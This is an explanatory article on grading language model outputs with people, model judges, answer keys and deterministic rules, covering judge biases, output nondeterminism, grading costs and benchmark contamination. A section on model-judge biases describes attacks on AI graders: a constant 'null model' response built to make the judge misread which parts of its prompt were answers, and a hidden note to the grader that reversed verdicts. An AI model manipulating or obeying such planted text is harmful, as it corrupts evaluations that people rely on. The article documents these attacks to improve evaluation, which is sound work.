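# Grading language model outputs with deterministic rules instead of people, model judges or answer keys

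## Four ways to grade a language model's answer

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and writes a reply. Researchers and companies usually measure how good a model is at something with a benchmark, which is a collection of test items together with a grader. Each item consists of a prompt and anything else the grader needs, such as a correct answer. The grader is the person, program or second model that scores each reply, and the benchmark's main result is normally the average score. For example, GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level maths word problems, has 1,319 test items, and a model's result is the percentage it gets right.

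Writers use different terms. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for test builders from the AI company Anthropic, calls an item a "task" and each attempt at it a "trial". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the intergovernmental International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tests and notes in a footnote that others call this a benchmark.

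### One prompt, four graders

Suppose a model is given a news story and the prompt "Summarise this article in exactly five sentences". The prompt contains a request (summarise the article) and a constraint on the answer (exactly five sentences). The model writes five fluent sentences but gets the date of the main event wrong.

A human rater reads the article and the summary and gives a score, such as 3 out of 5, or compares summaries from two models and picks the better one. The public website Chatbot Arena has visitors choose between replies in this way and converts their votes into a rating for each model. A careful rater will catch the wrong date, but a hurried one may miss it and may not count the sentences.

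A model judge is a second language model that grades the answer in place of a human rater. Its prompt contains the article, the summary and grading instructions, often including a rubric, which is a list of score levels with the criteria for each. The judge replies in ordinary text, and a small program extracts the grade. The wrong date lowers the grade only if the judge notices it. In Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the default instructions tell the judge to write "GRADE: C" (correct) or "GRADE: I" (incorrect), and a search pattern extracts the letter. Judges can also choose between two summaries, and they can work with or without a reference text, as *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes.

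An answer key is a file of reference answers prepared in advance. Here it would hold a reference summary of the article, and a program would compare the new summary with it. Nearly every good summary would fail a test for identical wording, so graders of free text tend to measure overlap instead. ROUGE and BLEU, two long-established measures, count the words and short word sequences that the two texts share and return a number between 0 and 1. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) calls such measures insufficient for open-ended writing. In this example, the program doesn't check the summary against the article, so a wrong date would change only a word or two of the overlap, and a sixth sentence might even raise the score. Answer keys work much better for questions with one short answer, such as a number or a name.

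A rule goes straight to the constraint. The program splits the summary into sentences, counts them, and returns a pass if there are five. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *StructTest*, a benchmark that relies on rules of this sort, write the check as a formula:

Score = 1 if len(y) = N, and 0 otherwise

where y is the model's output, len(y) is its number of sentences, and N is the number that the prompt asked for. The program needs neither the article nor a reference summary. The summary with the wrong date passes, and so would five sentences about something else entirely.

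### Where the truth comes from

Code can grade an answer by applying a rule or by comparing it with a key, so "grading by code" doesn't distinguish the two methods. Anthropic's guide lists string matching as a code-based grader, alongside pass-or-fail tests and static analysis, which inspects a program without running it. In Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, an exact-match test typically evens out spaces and capital letters, then compares the output with a predefined correct answer. Code can also compare mathematical answers by value. UK AISI's *Scorers*, a documentation page for Inspect, lists a function that does this across fractions, roots, percentages and algebra. A plain text comparison would treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, a mismatch that Gupta and Joshi (2026) use to introduce their survey of grading errors in *Checking the Checkers*.

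Both sorts of program are checkers: they take a model's answer and return pass or fail by fixed rules, always giving the same verdict for the same input. An answer key stores a right answer that somebody settled beforehand and the program could not have worked out, whereas a rule lets the program compute the property it needs from the prompt and the response. If the prompt asks for five sentences, the program needs only that number and the sentences in the response.

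One way to tell answer-key grading from rule-based grading is to check whether the grader needs reference answers. A checker for "What is the capital of Australia?" needs one, but a checker for "Reply in capital letters only" can work from the reply alone.

Some benchmarks grade the same item with both an answer key and a rule. Chen and colleagues take questions from GSM8K, which has an answer key, and tell the model to present its result in one of seven styles, chosen at random. The model gets credit only if its number matches the key and its presentation follows the rule.

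### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule is a property test, which looks for a count, a format or a keyword. If the prompt forbids commas, for example, the checker searches the response for a comma. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark, IFEval, from constraints like this one. They call them "verifiable instructions", meaning that a simple, deterministic program can decide whether a response complied. The benchmark's 541 prompts use 25 types of these instructions, including a minimum number of words, a required closing phrase, and output in JSON (a standard format for structured data).

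Property tests can involve calculation. In *Build rule-based evaluations*, a tutorial from Google's Chrome for Developers, a model generates colour themes for websites, and a checker computes the contrast between the text and background colours, so nobody has to decide the right colours in advance. The ratio must be at least 4.5 to 1, so dark grey text on black, at 1.66 to 1, fails.

In the next kind, a program constructs the expected output. One StructTest task gives the model a piece of code and a list of new variable names, and the checker makes the replacements itself and compares the two texts. Another asks the model to add a print statement wherever the code creates a new variable. The checker parses the code into a tree of its grammatical parts, finds the places where variables first appear, inserts the print statements from a template, and requires an exact match. The comparison is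 the same as with an answer key, but because a program writes the expected text, it can do so for any new piece of code without a person solving the item first. The method depends on the instruction leaving only one acceptable output. If the model may choose how to word its print statements, an exact match will reject acceptable answers.

When a question has many acceptable answers, a solver or simulator can test whichever one the model proposes. For example, the model answers a box-pushing puzzle with a list of moves, and the checker replays them to see whether every box ends on a goal. The checker needs no stored solution, and replaying moves is far easier than finding them. This puzzle appears in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), which takes its tasks from the software library that *REASONING GYM* (2025) introduced. Each task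 in the library pairs a program that generates puzzles with one that verifies answers.

Some puzzles require the best valid answer. If the task is to find the shortest route, a simulator can confirm that a route reaches its destination but not that it is the shortest, so the checker also needs a solver that finds the optimum. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026), a set of visual reasoning tasks, keeps all admissible answers when a task allows several, and compares the model's answer with the solver's optimum when a task requires the best one.

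The last kind runs the answer as code. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, for example, the checker runs the function on 3, 1, 2 and checks that it returns 1, 2, 3. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of coding ability, the model receives a bug report from a public Python project and edits the code. Its solution passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the others still do. In StructTest, the model instead receives a working program and writes five sets of inputs for it. The checker runs the program on each set and passes the answer if nothing crashes.

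Grading by running code is close to using an answer key, because a person often wrote the tests and stored the expected outputs. But the tests are run on the model's program and don't require a copy of the correct program, so two programmers can solve the problem in quite different ways and both pass. Gupta and Joshi put proof checking in the same group. Software such as Lean accepts any formal proof whose steps hold.

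Interest in rules comes from three complaints about the other graders. Human grading is expensive and hard to scale. Stylistic features, such as length, can bias model judges. And models may have seen the stored answers of a public benchmark during training, a problem known as contamination. Zhou, Lu and colleagues raised the cost of human grading and the possible bias of model judges in 2023, and Chen and colleagues added contamination a year later.

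### A deterministic checker does not make the model deterministic

The word "deterministic" describes only the grading step. A checker returns the same verdict every time it grades the same summary, but the model may write many different summaries if it is given the same prompt repeatedly, some with five sentences and some with six.

A model's replies to the same prompt vary partly by design. The model writes its reply in small pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the reply repeatable but in practice often doesn't.

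Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to the way servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't control, and it affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so that order can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

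Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured grading and writing separately. The experiment ran a small model at temperature 0 on 3,380 items from five benchmarks of maths, general knowledge and programming. Regrading the saved outputs of three runs changed none of the 10,140 pass-or-fail verdicts. Restarting the same model with the same settings changed 24.56% of its outputs and 1.38% of the verdicts.

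On one GSM8K problem, the model gave the correct answer, 26, after each of three restarts. Then Rane switched on a speed-up that reuses earlier computation and should not change the output. The new text matched the old for almost half its length, then gained one word in a restated sentence and ended with the wrong answer, 13. Other answers flipped from wrong to right, so overall accuracy changed by only 0.02 percentage points.

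Rane also tried software that keeps the order of arithmetic fixed regardless of batch size. With it, the model produced identical text on every item after restarts and ran about 4% slower. So repeatable output is possible for someone who controls the server, which people who send prompts to a company's model over the internet usually don't.

Longer tasks leave more room for a small difference to grow. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of one coding model on 980 web-development tasks, again at temperature 0, and 113 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found that single-run pass rates on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across 60,000 attempts. Even with an exact checker, a two-point lead on one run of a test like that is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

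Running each item several times helps, up to a point. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, split the uncertainty of a score into two parts. With N problems and R runs of each, the variance of the score is

(1/N) × (B + W/R)

where B measures how much the problems differ in difficulty for the model, and W measures how much its result on a single problem varies between runs. More runs shrink only W/R. More problems shrink everything. On 99 programming problems, with a temperature of 0.3, models passed or failed about 80% of the problems on all five runs, so B dominated. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's margin of error by only about 14%. For someone with a fixed budget this favours writing more items, though the balance shifts if a new item costs much more than another run. At least two runs are necessary in any case, because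 a single run gives no estimate of W.

The checker in the same experiment was not fully deterministic. It was the official judge of the programming site LeetCode, which fails any program that runs too long, and 7.3% of the runs failed for that reason. Running time depends on the machine and on what else it is doing, so identical code can pass on one submission and fail on the next unless it finishes well within the time limit.

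## Choosing between people, model judges and rules

Answer keys work badly for longer writing, so test builders mostly choose between people, model judges and rules to grade it. A single prompt may need more than one of these.

### The cost of human grading

People charge by the hour, and grading is slow. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, administrative assistants graded school essays at their normal pay of $60 an hour. Each assistant took about five hours to grade 47 essays, which cost about $300, or a little over $6 an essay. On Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for online tasks, the same five hours would cost about $80.

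Comparing two long answers takes people longer still. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, timed 20 graduate-level researchers as they chose the better of two answers. The researchers needed 7.3 minutes per pair when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when all the answers came from one model. Feng and colleagues estimate that the 19,500 comparisons in a full run of the test would take people about 100 days and cost about $82,000, while a cheap model judge finishes in under an hour for less than $7.

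Human raters are expensive, and they still often disagree. Feng and colleagues cite two well-known collections of human preferences in which raters agreed 63% and 66% of the time. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two language researchers labeled 400 pairs of answers as "A", "B" or "tie", and their labels matched on 66.5% of them. Some of those matches were due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.48. The study had dropped a third researcher under quality criteria set in advance, so an unfiltered group would probably have agreed less.

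People disagree more often about which answer is better when the two answers are similar. Feng and colleagues showed each pair of answers to two people, in opposite orders. The two people's preferences conflicted on 14.5% of the pairs from the six different models and on 33.2% of the pairs from the single model. So people are fairly reliable at telling a strong model from a weak one, but much less reliable at choosing between two similar answers, which is what a developer comparing two versions of the same model usually needs.

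### Public votes

Voting sites don't have to pay raters because visitors do the rating for free. Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Chatbot Arena, shows each visitor two replies from unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation for several turns before picking a winner or declaring a tie, and sees the models' names only after voting.

The usual way to turn such votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength β and sets

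P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Software finds the model strengths that best fit the votes and rescales them so that a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds. A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64% of the time. A newly released model took weeks or even months to collect enough votes on Chatbot Arena, according to *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024).

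Votes are associated with the presentation of replies as well as their content. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA. They added a term to β_A − β_B in the formula for each difference in style between the two replies, such as the amount of bold text. A reply with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after allowing for which models wrote the replies and for other formatting such as headings and lists. This would raise an even chance of winning to 54%. The 19% figure fell to 11% when the analysis also included length and language. Greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds, and a more varied vocabulary with 16.8%. In the preference data behind *WorldPM* (2025), by contrast, length had more influence than formatting.

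The same calculation produces a ranking with the measured style differences removed. Correcting for formatting alone moved one version of Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th, and the full correction moved 36 of the 116 models at least ten places.

It's unclear whether the corrected ranking is better. The votes don't show why a reply won. A long reply may win because it is more complete, and bold text may help readers find what they need, so the correction can remove credit for real quality along with the bias. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the corrected one measured ability better. They recommend publishing the two side by side.

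### Biases of model judges

Model judges' verdicts can also depend on things that shouldn't matter. A judge with position bias favors an answer because of its place in the prompt, usually the first. One with length bias rates longer answers higher even when the extra words add nothing. One with self-preference gives higher marks to its own answers, or to those of closely related models, than other judges do.

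Deliberate cheating is a separate problem. In October 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested three popular benchmarks that used a version of GPT-4 as the judge. They submitted a "null model", a program that gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt, which a human rater would have given no credit.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified real model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, corrected for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
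| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Fixed texts that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of the time. The successful text was designed to make the judge misread which parts of its prompt were the answers, and an automated search then strengthened it. The search used a public set of prompts, so the cheat didn't depend on seeing the benchmarks' own questions. AlpacaEval's length correction raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the text was short.

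Judges have changed since then, but some can still be manipulated. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* tried 15 attacks on 13 models in 2025 and found that judges were still susceptible and that no defence was best on every measure. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) put a note to the grader in the worse of two answers. The note reversed between 0.4% and 2.3% of the correct verdicts of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, but 77.3% of those of a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B. This attack was much cruder than the one from 2024, so the low figures don't prove that a determined cheat would fail.

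For ordinary biases, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026. They changed one irrelevant thing in each prompt and counted how many verdicts flipped. Because a judge may also change its verdict when it sees an identical prompt again, they subtracted those random flips:

bias = share of verdicts that flip after the change − share that flip on a plain repeat

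Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for the two older judges, and at most 6% for any of the newer ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, whereas all five newer judges penalised padding enough to shift their verdicts against the better answer when it was the padded one. Emotional tone affected the newer judges as much as the older ones. Part of that effect may be sound judgement, though, because GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the answers for the tone test and may have made them less clear as well as more emotional.

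Self-preference is harder to measure because the answers from a judge's own family may actually be better. Awuni and colleagues had four families of open models judge each other's answers. Qwen judges gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available credit, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. Yi judges gave Yi answers 49.7%, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. Both families therefore favoured their own answers by 7.6 percentage points, even though Yi judges gave theirs less than half the credit. Across all four families the preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it remained after controlling for length and for human opinions of quality.

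Familiarity may explain much of this preference, since the judges could predict text from their own model family more easily. These models date from 2024 and were poor judges in other ways. In 55.4% of their verdicts, the winner changed when the answers were swapped.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same bias even when judges applied objective criteria, in this case the IFEval constraints, which a program can check. Using a model judge for such a constraint therefore introduces a bias that a rule would avoid, and it costs more.

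### Corrections and how well they work

A simple remedy for position bias is to ask the judge about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and average the results. This doubles the number of judge calls. In the rubric study, a committee of judges from different model families helped reduce self-preference. Length corrections such as the one in AlpacaEval work on ordinary answers, but they don't stop cheating, as the null model's results showed.

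A stronger judge is often the most effective correction. On JudgeBench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones, Subramanian measured 70.1% accuracy for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% when it answered at once and 93.1% when it reasoned first.

Evaluators can reserve strong judges for hard cases. A newer type of judge, the typed decision model, gives a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues found that a 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much as the typical decision model, though all eight decision models they tested had position bias. Subramanian had a decision model grade every item on an instruction-following test, then sent the 17% it was least sure of to Opus 5.5. Accuracy was 91.7%, the same as with Opus alone. On JudgeBench, accuracy was about two points below Opus alone even when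 60% of items went to Opus, so the saving is smaller when the judge has to work out whether an answer is correct.

Another popular remedy is to split a rubric into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the answer name the cause of the fault?" This mainly helps weaker judges. In Subramanian's tests, checklists raised the accuracy of four of the weaker decision models by 8 to 17 points on instruction-following, but the five strongest gained almost nothing.

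Dev and colleagues saw a similar pattern with 48 biology answers, each graded against a list of up to 22 points. They measured error as the average distance from the experts' score, as a share of the scale. Asking about one point at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. The stronger GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.120 to 0.144, which could be chance. On school essays, where quality doesn't divide neatly into points, every model had a larger error with a split rubric than with a single rubric in one prompt.

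More generally, it helps to settle the criteria before grading. Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. Contradictory verdicts fell by 16.1%, which suggests that judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next.

The RAND study also compared model judges with people who weren't experts. With a single rubric, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.134 on the essays, compared with 0.159 for the administrative assistants. On the biology answers, its error was 0.120, compared with 0.187 for research assistants with little training in biology. After allowing for differences between individual graders, the model's lead was 3 percentage points on the essays and too small to distinguish from chance on the biology answers.

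The model graded the 47 essays in ten seconds for $0.19, compared with five hours and $300 for a person. Each task had only three human graders, and newer models would probably do better than GPT-4.1. Dev and colleagues also needed grades from experts to know how far off the people and the models were.

### Programs as judges, and the bias of the person who writes the rule

Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a system called PAJAMA to test whether rules could fully replace a model judge. They had GPT-4o write 52 Python programs that score an answer for structure, relevance, readability, bias, factual accuracy or safety. Each program scores two answers separately and votes for the one with the higher score, and a statistical method gives more weight to the programs that appear more reliable. Generating all 52 programs cost $0.053, while model judges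 would have cost between $133 and $300 for each of the three datasets in the study.

The researchers then tested four biases by swapping the order of the answers or by adding gendered language, rich formatting or references without evidence. PAJAMA kept its verdict in 64.19% of cases, against 48.36% for a judge based on the open model Qwen2.5-14B. Excluding the order test, the researchers report that the biased answer won 20.26% of the time with PAJAMA and 43.97% with Qwen. However, PAJAMA's results for the three individual biases average about 15%, so one of the published numbers must be wrong. Most of the improvement came from the test with added references, where the biased answer won 81.22% of the time with Qwen and 2.82% with PAJAMA. PAJAMA did worse than Qwen on gendered language.

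The order of the two answers still affected PAJAMA's verdicts, even though each program scores one answer at a time. The verdict stayed the same in only 85.92% of cases when the answers were swapped. Ties are a likely reason, because a program votes for the first answer only if its score is strictly higher, so a tie always goes to the second.

PAJAMA was also less accurate than a model judge. Huang and colleagues trained small models on the verdicts of one or the other, then tested them on new pairs from the same dataset. On one dataset, the model trained on PAJAMA's verdicts chose correctly 72.82% of the time, compared with 82.88% for the model trained on the model judge's verdicts. PAJAMA looks more useful as a cheap first filter than as a replacement for a good judge.

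A rule can also be biased. PAJAMA's "structure" programs give more points for headings, emphasised text and linking words such as "therefore". The French voters had much the same preference, but here it is written into the code. The programs apply it equally to every answer, but a model that writes in plain paragraphs will lose points every time.

A rule can also favour models whose training data follows its conventions. Chen and colleagues cite MetaMathQA, a maths training dataset whose solutions introduce the final answer with particular phrases. Its evaluation program looks for the same phrases, so a model trained on other data can solve a problem and get no credit. Their own benchmark, StructTest, states the required format in the prompt, which gives every model the same chance to comply.

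Choosing what to test also takes judgement. Someone who writes only rules will tend to choose requirements that are easy to count, and an output can meet all of them without doing what was requested. Having a language model write the checker doesn't remove this problem and can add faults. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of model-written tests for software repairs were defective.

Still, a rule's bias is easier to find than a model judge's. Anyone can read the line of code that rewards headings and delete it if they disagree with it. It took thousands of test prompts to discover that a model judge gives padded answers lower scores, and nobody can remove that bias by editing a line.

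### Dividing a prompt among graders

These results suggest a procedure for dividing up the work. The evaluator splits the prompt into separate requirements, writes a definition of each, and asks two questions about it:

1. Would two careful people who follow the definition always agree on whether an answer meets the requirement?
2. Can code compute it from the prompt and the answer?

If people would agree on the grade and code can compute it, a rule should do the grading. If people would agree but code can't compute the grade, a model judge is usually the right choice, because the evaluator can measure its errors against the grade people agree on. If people would disagree, the evaluator can either define the requirement more precisely or accept that it is a matter of opinion, have several people rate the answers, and report how much their ratings differ. An easy way to test whether people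 agree is to have two people grade the same 20 answers separately.

A rule may be a poor choice when the answer is yes only to the second question. For example, code can compute a readability score to test whether a text is "easy to understand", but common readability formulas mostly reflect the length of words and sentences. The score will be exact but may not match how easy readers find the text.

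Suppose an online shop wants to test this prompt: "Summarise this complaint for the refunds team in exactly four bullet points of at most 25 words each. Include the order number. Leave out the customer's name and email address. Say what the customer wants, add nothing that isn't in the messages, and keep a neutral tone."

| Requirement | Would two people agree? | Can code compute it? | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
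| Four bullet points | Yes, if a bullet point is a line starting with a hyphen | Yes | Rule |
| At most 25 words each | Yes, if spaces separate words | Yes | Rule |
| Order number included | Yes | Yes, if order numbers follow a fixed pattern | Rule |
| No email address | Yes | Yes | Rule |
| No customer name | Yes | Not reliably | Model judge |
| Says what the customer wants | Nearly always | No | Model judge |
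| Adds nothing | Usually, after checking the messages | No | Model judge |
| Neutral tone | No | No | People, or a tighter definition |

A text search for the customer's name would raise false alarms for names that are also ordinary words, such as Will or Grace, and would miss nicknames. For tone, the shop might replace "neutral" with "contains no sarcasm, blame or exclamation marks". A rule can check for exclamation marks, and the judge can check for sarcasm and blame.

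The prices above allow a rough budget for grading 10,000 answers. The human graders in the RAND study took five minutes over each biology answer, so 10,000 answers would take 833 hours at that speed. Lukassen and colleagues report that the five model judges from 2026 cost $0.31 to $7.28 per 1,000 judgments, and decision models cost $0.02 to $0.20. Their judges compared pairs of answers, so a judge that reads one complaint and one summary may cost somewhat more or less. A guess for the rules is four hours of writing and testing at $60 an hour.

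| Grader | Cost of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|
| One person per answer, at $60 an hour | $50,000 |
| One person per answer, at Prolific's rate of about $16 an hour | $13,300 |
| Language model as judge | $3 to $73 |
| Decision model as judge | $0.20 to $2 |
| Rules | $240 to write, then almost nothing to run |

Only people or a model judge could cover every requirement in the prompt, and a model judge needs checking. Having two people each grade a sample of 200 answers adds about $530 to $2,000. If the judge matches them on 90% of the sample, the true agreement rate is probably between 86% and 94%. Using rules for the countable requirements, a judge for the others and people for the sample costs roughly $800 to $2,300 in total. The judge's fee is at most $73 of that, so choosing a weaker one to save money makes little sense.

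## How memorised answers inflate scores and what a rule removes

Answer keys are easy to apply and have none of a model judge's biases, but if the answers were in a model's training data (contamination), the model can score well without being able to do the task.

### How answers reach a model

The simplest way for benchmark answers to reach a model is a direct copy in its training data. Researchers publish most benchmarks online, and companies train language models on much of the internet. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points to repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub that store benchmark problems alongside the official solutions. Data that developers prepare themselves can also contain copies. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model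 Olmo 3 for items from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. One of the fine-tuning datasets contained at least 49.5% of the test set word for word. The Olmo team had been reporting scores on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error.

Paraphrases are harder to find than exact copies. One item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo's training data contains a program that does this with different variable names and a different method. Developers usually filter their data by deleting text that shares long strings of words or characters with a benchmark, which misses cases like this. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the near-duplicates they had found. The best filter removed 6.5% of the near-duplicates for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. All the filters together removed 10.87%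 for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

Developers also train models on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. Some of it is made by rephrasing existing material, so a benchmark item in that material can reappear in many new versions. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, notes that large models often generate the training data for smaller ones, which makes contamination harder to avoid. Prompts that testers send to a company's model can also contaminate training data if the company keeps them and trains on them.

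A model with a web search tool can look up a published answer during the test. This inflates the score in the same way as contamination, though it isn't strictly contamination because the answer doesn't come from the training data. Filtering that data can't prevent it, so the tester has to block the search or keep the answers off the web.

### Fresh versions of an old test

One way to measure the effect is to write a new test as hard as the old one and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model.

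The comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult, so the researchers matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. They also showed people four GSM8K problems and a new one and asked them to pick the odd one out. People were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

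Some models still did worse on it, by up to 8%. The drops were most consistent in the Phi and Mistral families. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test items tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation, though the relationship was loose (Spearman's r² = 0.36).

The accuracy of the leading models of the time fell little or not at all. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic for memorised answers to make no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Memorisation also accounted for only part of the weaker models' scores. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, yet it solved more than half of the new problems.

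*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) took a cheaper approach, turning GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Talwar cites it and GSM1k as evidence that GSM8K scores are a poor measure of performance on new problems. Such templates help detect a model that has memorised a final number, but are less likely to detect one that has memorised the solution steps and can insert new numbers. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about tests of this type, which cover only a tiny part of the possible problems.

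*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which models did much worse on Codeforces problems published after their training data ended than on earlier ones. Performance on the earlier problems was closely related to how often a problem appeared on GitHub.

### Completing a problem from its beginning

Wu and colleagues tested for memorisation by showing a model the first part of a maths problem and letting it continue. For example, they gave Qwen2.5-7B only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", exactly as in the MATH-500 benchmark, and then gave the correct answer, 7.

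Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.60% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, did so in 3.80%. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem. Qwen did so for 6 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, and for none from the 2025 AIME.

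A few exact completions would have been weak evidence of memorisation, because the end of a question can be easy to guess. When Wu and colleagues showed 80% of each problem, both models completed 5% of the problems in the new LiveMathBench. The test also detects only text that a model can reproduce exactly, so a model that learned from paraphrases may complete nothing.

Contamination had already misled research on training methods. Several groups had reported that Qwen2.5 improved at maths after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers, even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced the gain on MATH-500, then repeated the training with new arithmetic problems generated by a program. On these problems, only rewards for correct answers reliably improved the model's performance. They conclude that the random rewards had mostly helped Qwen2.5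 retrieve memorised answers. Part of the apparent gain also came from the model adapting to the format of the prompts.

### Training on near-duplicates

Training on a near-duplicate of a test item can help a model with that item, and Spiesberger and colleagues investigated whether it also helps with others in the same benchmark. They first searched 260 GB of Olmo 3's training text, which included all its fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the rest. Software found passages similar in meaning to each test item, and a model judge decided which were near-duplicates. Every MBPP item had at least one, as did 75.9% of CodeForces items. The CodeForces figure is probably too low, because the judge missed some near-duplicates that people had identified and the search skipped most of the data.

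The researchers then split three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on one half, using either exact copies or near-duplicates with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They tested it on the original items from both halves. MuSR, the first benchmark in the table, consists of reasoning questions about short stories.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | After exact copies: trained half / other half | After near-duplicates: trained half / other half |
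|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.8% / 86.2% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 percentage points on items it had never seen in any form. Training on texts that resembled the items without duplicating them had almost no effect. Training on near-duplicates affected ZebraLogic scores much less, but Olmo had already trained on about half of that benchmark, so the result is hard to interpret.

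The gains are more likely to reflect real skill if they extend to other tests. After training on MuSR, the model did no better on TrueDetective, a separate set of mystery puzzles. This is weak evidence against real skill, because the model scored 28% there and guessing gives about 24%. Training on near-duplicates of MBPP raised its score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so it may have learned something more general.

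A further experiment used a realistic amount of contamination. The researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item, and applied the same rate to MuSR. They mixed four near-duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items into a set of 10,000 examples and trained three models on it. On the other 125 items, these models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, more than half of the gap came from the clean version getting worse during training.

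### What an evaluator can learn from items a model has seen

Developers can't reliably remove near-duplicates. Talwar proved that an evaluator with no other information usually can't correct for them and estimate a model's true accuracy from a contaminated test.

The proof concerns a distribution D, meaning all the inputs of interest and how often each occurs. The evaluator has n test items drawn from D, the correct answers and the model's outputs on those items. The developer may have trained on the same items, and the evaluator knows nothing about how the developer built the model. Let a(n) be the share of D that remains after removing its n most common inputs. For ordinary accuracy, Talwar's theorem implies

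worst-case average error ≥ a(n) / 2

for any method of estimation. The average is over random draws of the test items, and the worst case is over the models that a developer could build.

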